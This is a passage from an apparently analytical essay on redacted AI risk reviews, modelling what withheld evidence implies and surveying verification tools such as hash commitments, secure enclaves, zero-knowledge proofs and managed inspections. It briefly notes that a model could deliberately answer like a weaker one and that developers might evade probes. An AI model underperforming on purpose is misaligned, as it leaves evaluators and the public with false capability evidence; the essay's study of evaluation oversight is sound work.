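Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a seller knows its product's quality and chooses whether to reveal it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who reveals nothing.

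Suppose a developer's risk level is 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the most dangerous and all three equally likely. Developers can't lie, but they can stay silent, and each wants to look as safe as possible. If they all stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, which is 2, so a developer at level 1 would do better to reveal its level. Once those developers have revealed theirs, the average among the rest is 2.5, so developers at level 2 reveal theirs too. That leaves only developers at level 3, so outsiders can conclude that any developer that stays silent is at level 3.

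The argument works only if everyone knows that the developer could have disclosed. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers the case where outsiders can't be sure of this because some silent companies may have nothing to disclose. The argument is also weaker if a developer could have a legitimate reason for silence.

Take twelve developers, four at each level, and let half of those at each level have a legitimate reason to stay silent. Two developers at each level then say nothing whatever their results. Of the other six, those at levels 1 and 2 disclose, while the two at level 3 hide among the developers with good reasons. The silent group now contains two developers at level 1, two at level 2 and four at level 3, so its average is

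(2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 3) ÷ 8 = 2.25

Developers at level 2 still gain by disclosing, because 2 is better than 2.25. Only those at level 3 hide by choice, and they look considerably safer than they are. If q is the share of developers with a legitimate reason, the average level of the silent ones is 3(1 + q)/(1 + 2q):

| Developers with a legitimate reason | Average level that silence implies | Share of silent developers at level 3 |
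|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.75 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.04 | 36% |

A dangerous developer gains more from secrecy when outsiders readily accept that it is necessary. Limiting redaction to narrow grounds helps outsiders even when nobody breaks the rules, because it leaves fewer innocent explanations for withheld evidence.

The calculation assumes that good reasons for silence are equally common at every level, which may not be true of AI research. A company whose research has sped up a lot probably has more valuable secrets, and it may also be nearer to dangerous capabilities. Suppose 20% of developers at level 1 have a legitimate reason, compared with 50% at level 2 and 80% at level 3. The overall share is still half, but silence now implies an average of about 2.47. McCandlish's roadmap argument is stronger for a company that has made more progress, so the better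 it justifies secrecy, the more progress Anthropic presumably has to hide.

The November redactions still don't prove the worst case. Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering conclusion, so the company wasn't simply hiding bad news. The model also assumes that everyone knows which way a company would like to mislead, but Anthropic's incentives are unclear because its planned share sale gave it a reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress. The redactions mostly leave outsiders with a wider range of plausible explanations for METR's findings.

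People may also be worse at interpreting silence than the theory assumes. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. A company can therefore gain from withholding evidence even when it has no good excuse.

The model supports publishing a dated notice of every review, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a silent company is withholding findings or was never reviewed. Notices also make exit clauses less harmful. Charnock and colleagues discuss these clauses as a way to attract reluctant companies. An exit clause lets a developer block the findings but not the notice, so a sceptical reader who saw a notice and then no report would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

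### Why it helps to say that a redaction matters

Evaluators can restore some of the lost information by stating whether the withheld material affects their conclusions. Suppose each of the eight silent developers from the earlier example lets an evaluator publish a redacted report. Six of them have a legitimate reason for the redactions. For three of those six, one at each level, the missing material has no bearing on risk, such as a customer's name or the layout of a data centre.

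If the evaluators say that the redactions don't matter for three of the developers, readers can rely on the remaining evidence and work out that these three are at levels 1, 2 and 3. The evaluators say that the redactions do matter for the other five. One of these is at level 1, one is at level 2 and three are at level 3, so their average level is (1 + 2 + 9) ÷ 5 = 2.4.

Without the statements, readers would have assigned a level of 2.25 to all eight developers. With them, readers correctly judge the three with harmless secrets, so those at levels 1 and 2 look safer than 2.25 and the one at level 3 looks more dangerous. A dangerous developer that hides by choice also looks slightly less safe than it would have without the statements.

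METR made a statement of this kind in November. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR had the same right in its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, where it says it described all the redactions important to its conclusions. OpenAI's practice of letting evaluators disclose "major" redactions could be less useful if "major" refers to length, because a short redaction may matter more than a long one.

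When an evaluator says that a redaction matters, outsiders still can't see the evidence or tell whether the evaluator interpreted it correctly. A second evaluator with the same access could check the interpretation. If both teams read the withheld material separately and agreed, the public would depend much less on METR's judgment alone. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators say publicly where their conclusions differ.

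### Ways to check without seeing

Some technical methods let a company prove a limited fact about secret material. Chemical plant inspectors use another approach, managed access, in which they see part of a site under agreed restrictions.

| Method | What outsiders can establish | What they still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A document revealed later is the one that the company fixed earlier | Whether the document is accurate or complete |
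| Secure hardware | This test, run on this model, gave this result, provided that the hardware is sound | Whether the test was adequate, or whether the company uses the same model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with these fixed weights gave this answer | Whether the question was a good one, or whether the model was holding back |
| Managed access | Inspectors found no violation in what they examined | What was in the places or records they didn't examine |

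A company can commit to a document without revealing it by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the text hasn't changed. The company should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the file contained only a number, such as 1.97, could hash every likely number until one matched the fingerprint.

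This takes almost no effort and would suit redacted reports well. METR and Anthropic could publish a separate fingerprint for each missing passage. Anthropic could then release a passage once it was no longer sensitive, without exposing the rest, and readers would know that nobody had rewritten it in the meantime. Evaluators could also publish fingerprints of their secret test questions before receiving a model, to show later that they hadn't chosen the questions to suit the result.

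A company can make a commitment and never reveal what it committed to. It could also commit to several different forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, it should register each commitment publicly, with a date and a description of what it covers.

Secure hardware can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer and evaluator first agree on the test program. The processor loads it and signs a statement of exactly which program is running. Both sides check the signature, then the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Only the agreed result comes out.

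Researchers have tried this on public models. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 for *Attestable Audits*. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used a small public model in place of a confidential one.

Confidential computing can add little to the computing cost of a test. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most ordinary language-model queries. At that rate, a test that uses $50,000 of computing would cost at most about $3,500 more. This estimate excludes engineers' time, and the largest models need many chips working together, which is harder to secure.

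The result is also only as trustworthy as the hardware. In 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from modern secure processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has when the test runs in its own data centre. Running the test in a neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights there.

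**Zero-knowledge proofs** replace trust in the hardware with mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the other person could only guess, and would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

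For an AI model, the developer first commits to the weights, then answers each question with a proof that these weights produced the answer. This would stop the kind of cheating in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where a developer returned the model's response to a different query. Their probes caught this only moderately well, whereas a developer could hardly produce a valid proof for the wrong query.

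These proofs are still slow to produce for large models. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced one for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 300 answers would take 75 hours. The most capable models are probably far larger, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times during one task. For now, producing proofs for a few randomly chosen answers makes more sense than producing them for a whole evaluation.

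Neither method would have replaced much of the evidence missing from METR's report. In principle, Anthropic could prove that a set of secret benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 by METR's formula. But it couldn't prove that the benchmarks measured progress well or that staff were candid in interviews. A proof also can't show that a capability is absent, because a model could deliberately answer like a weaker one, and the proof would only confirm that it gave those answers.

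The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request an inspection of almost any site in another member state. Under its "managed access" rules, the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in another way.

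That last duty would be valuable in agreements with AI companies. For example, a company that refused to share a training method might have to let an evaluator question the staff who developed it, or run an agreed test on the resulting model. Under Anthropic's arrangement, METR already gets broad access, with some subjects off limits.

Britain held practice inspections at sensitive sites before the treaty took effect, so governments could test the rules. But no country requested a real one in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well managed access works when a host is hiding something. The nearest trials at AI companies, METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic and the six-day Hugging Face investigation, were small. METR said some weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems, which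 is a good reason to let evaluators inspect systems directly.

The treaty also allows random selective access, in which inspectors choose some of the buildings to enter. Evaluators could use the same idea to check redactions. Suppose a company removes 40 passages from a report, four of them without good reason. An independent reader who examined ten of the 40 at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Examining 20 would raise the chance to about 95%. The public would learn whether the company was misusing its right to redact, and the unexamined passages would stay secret even from the reader.
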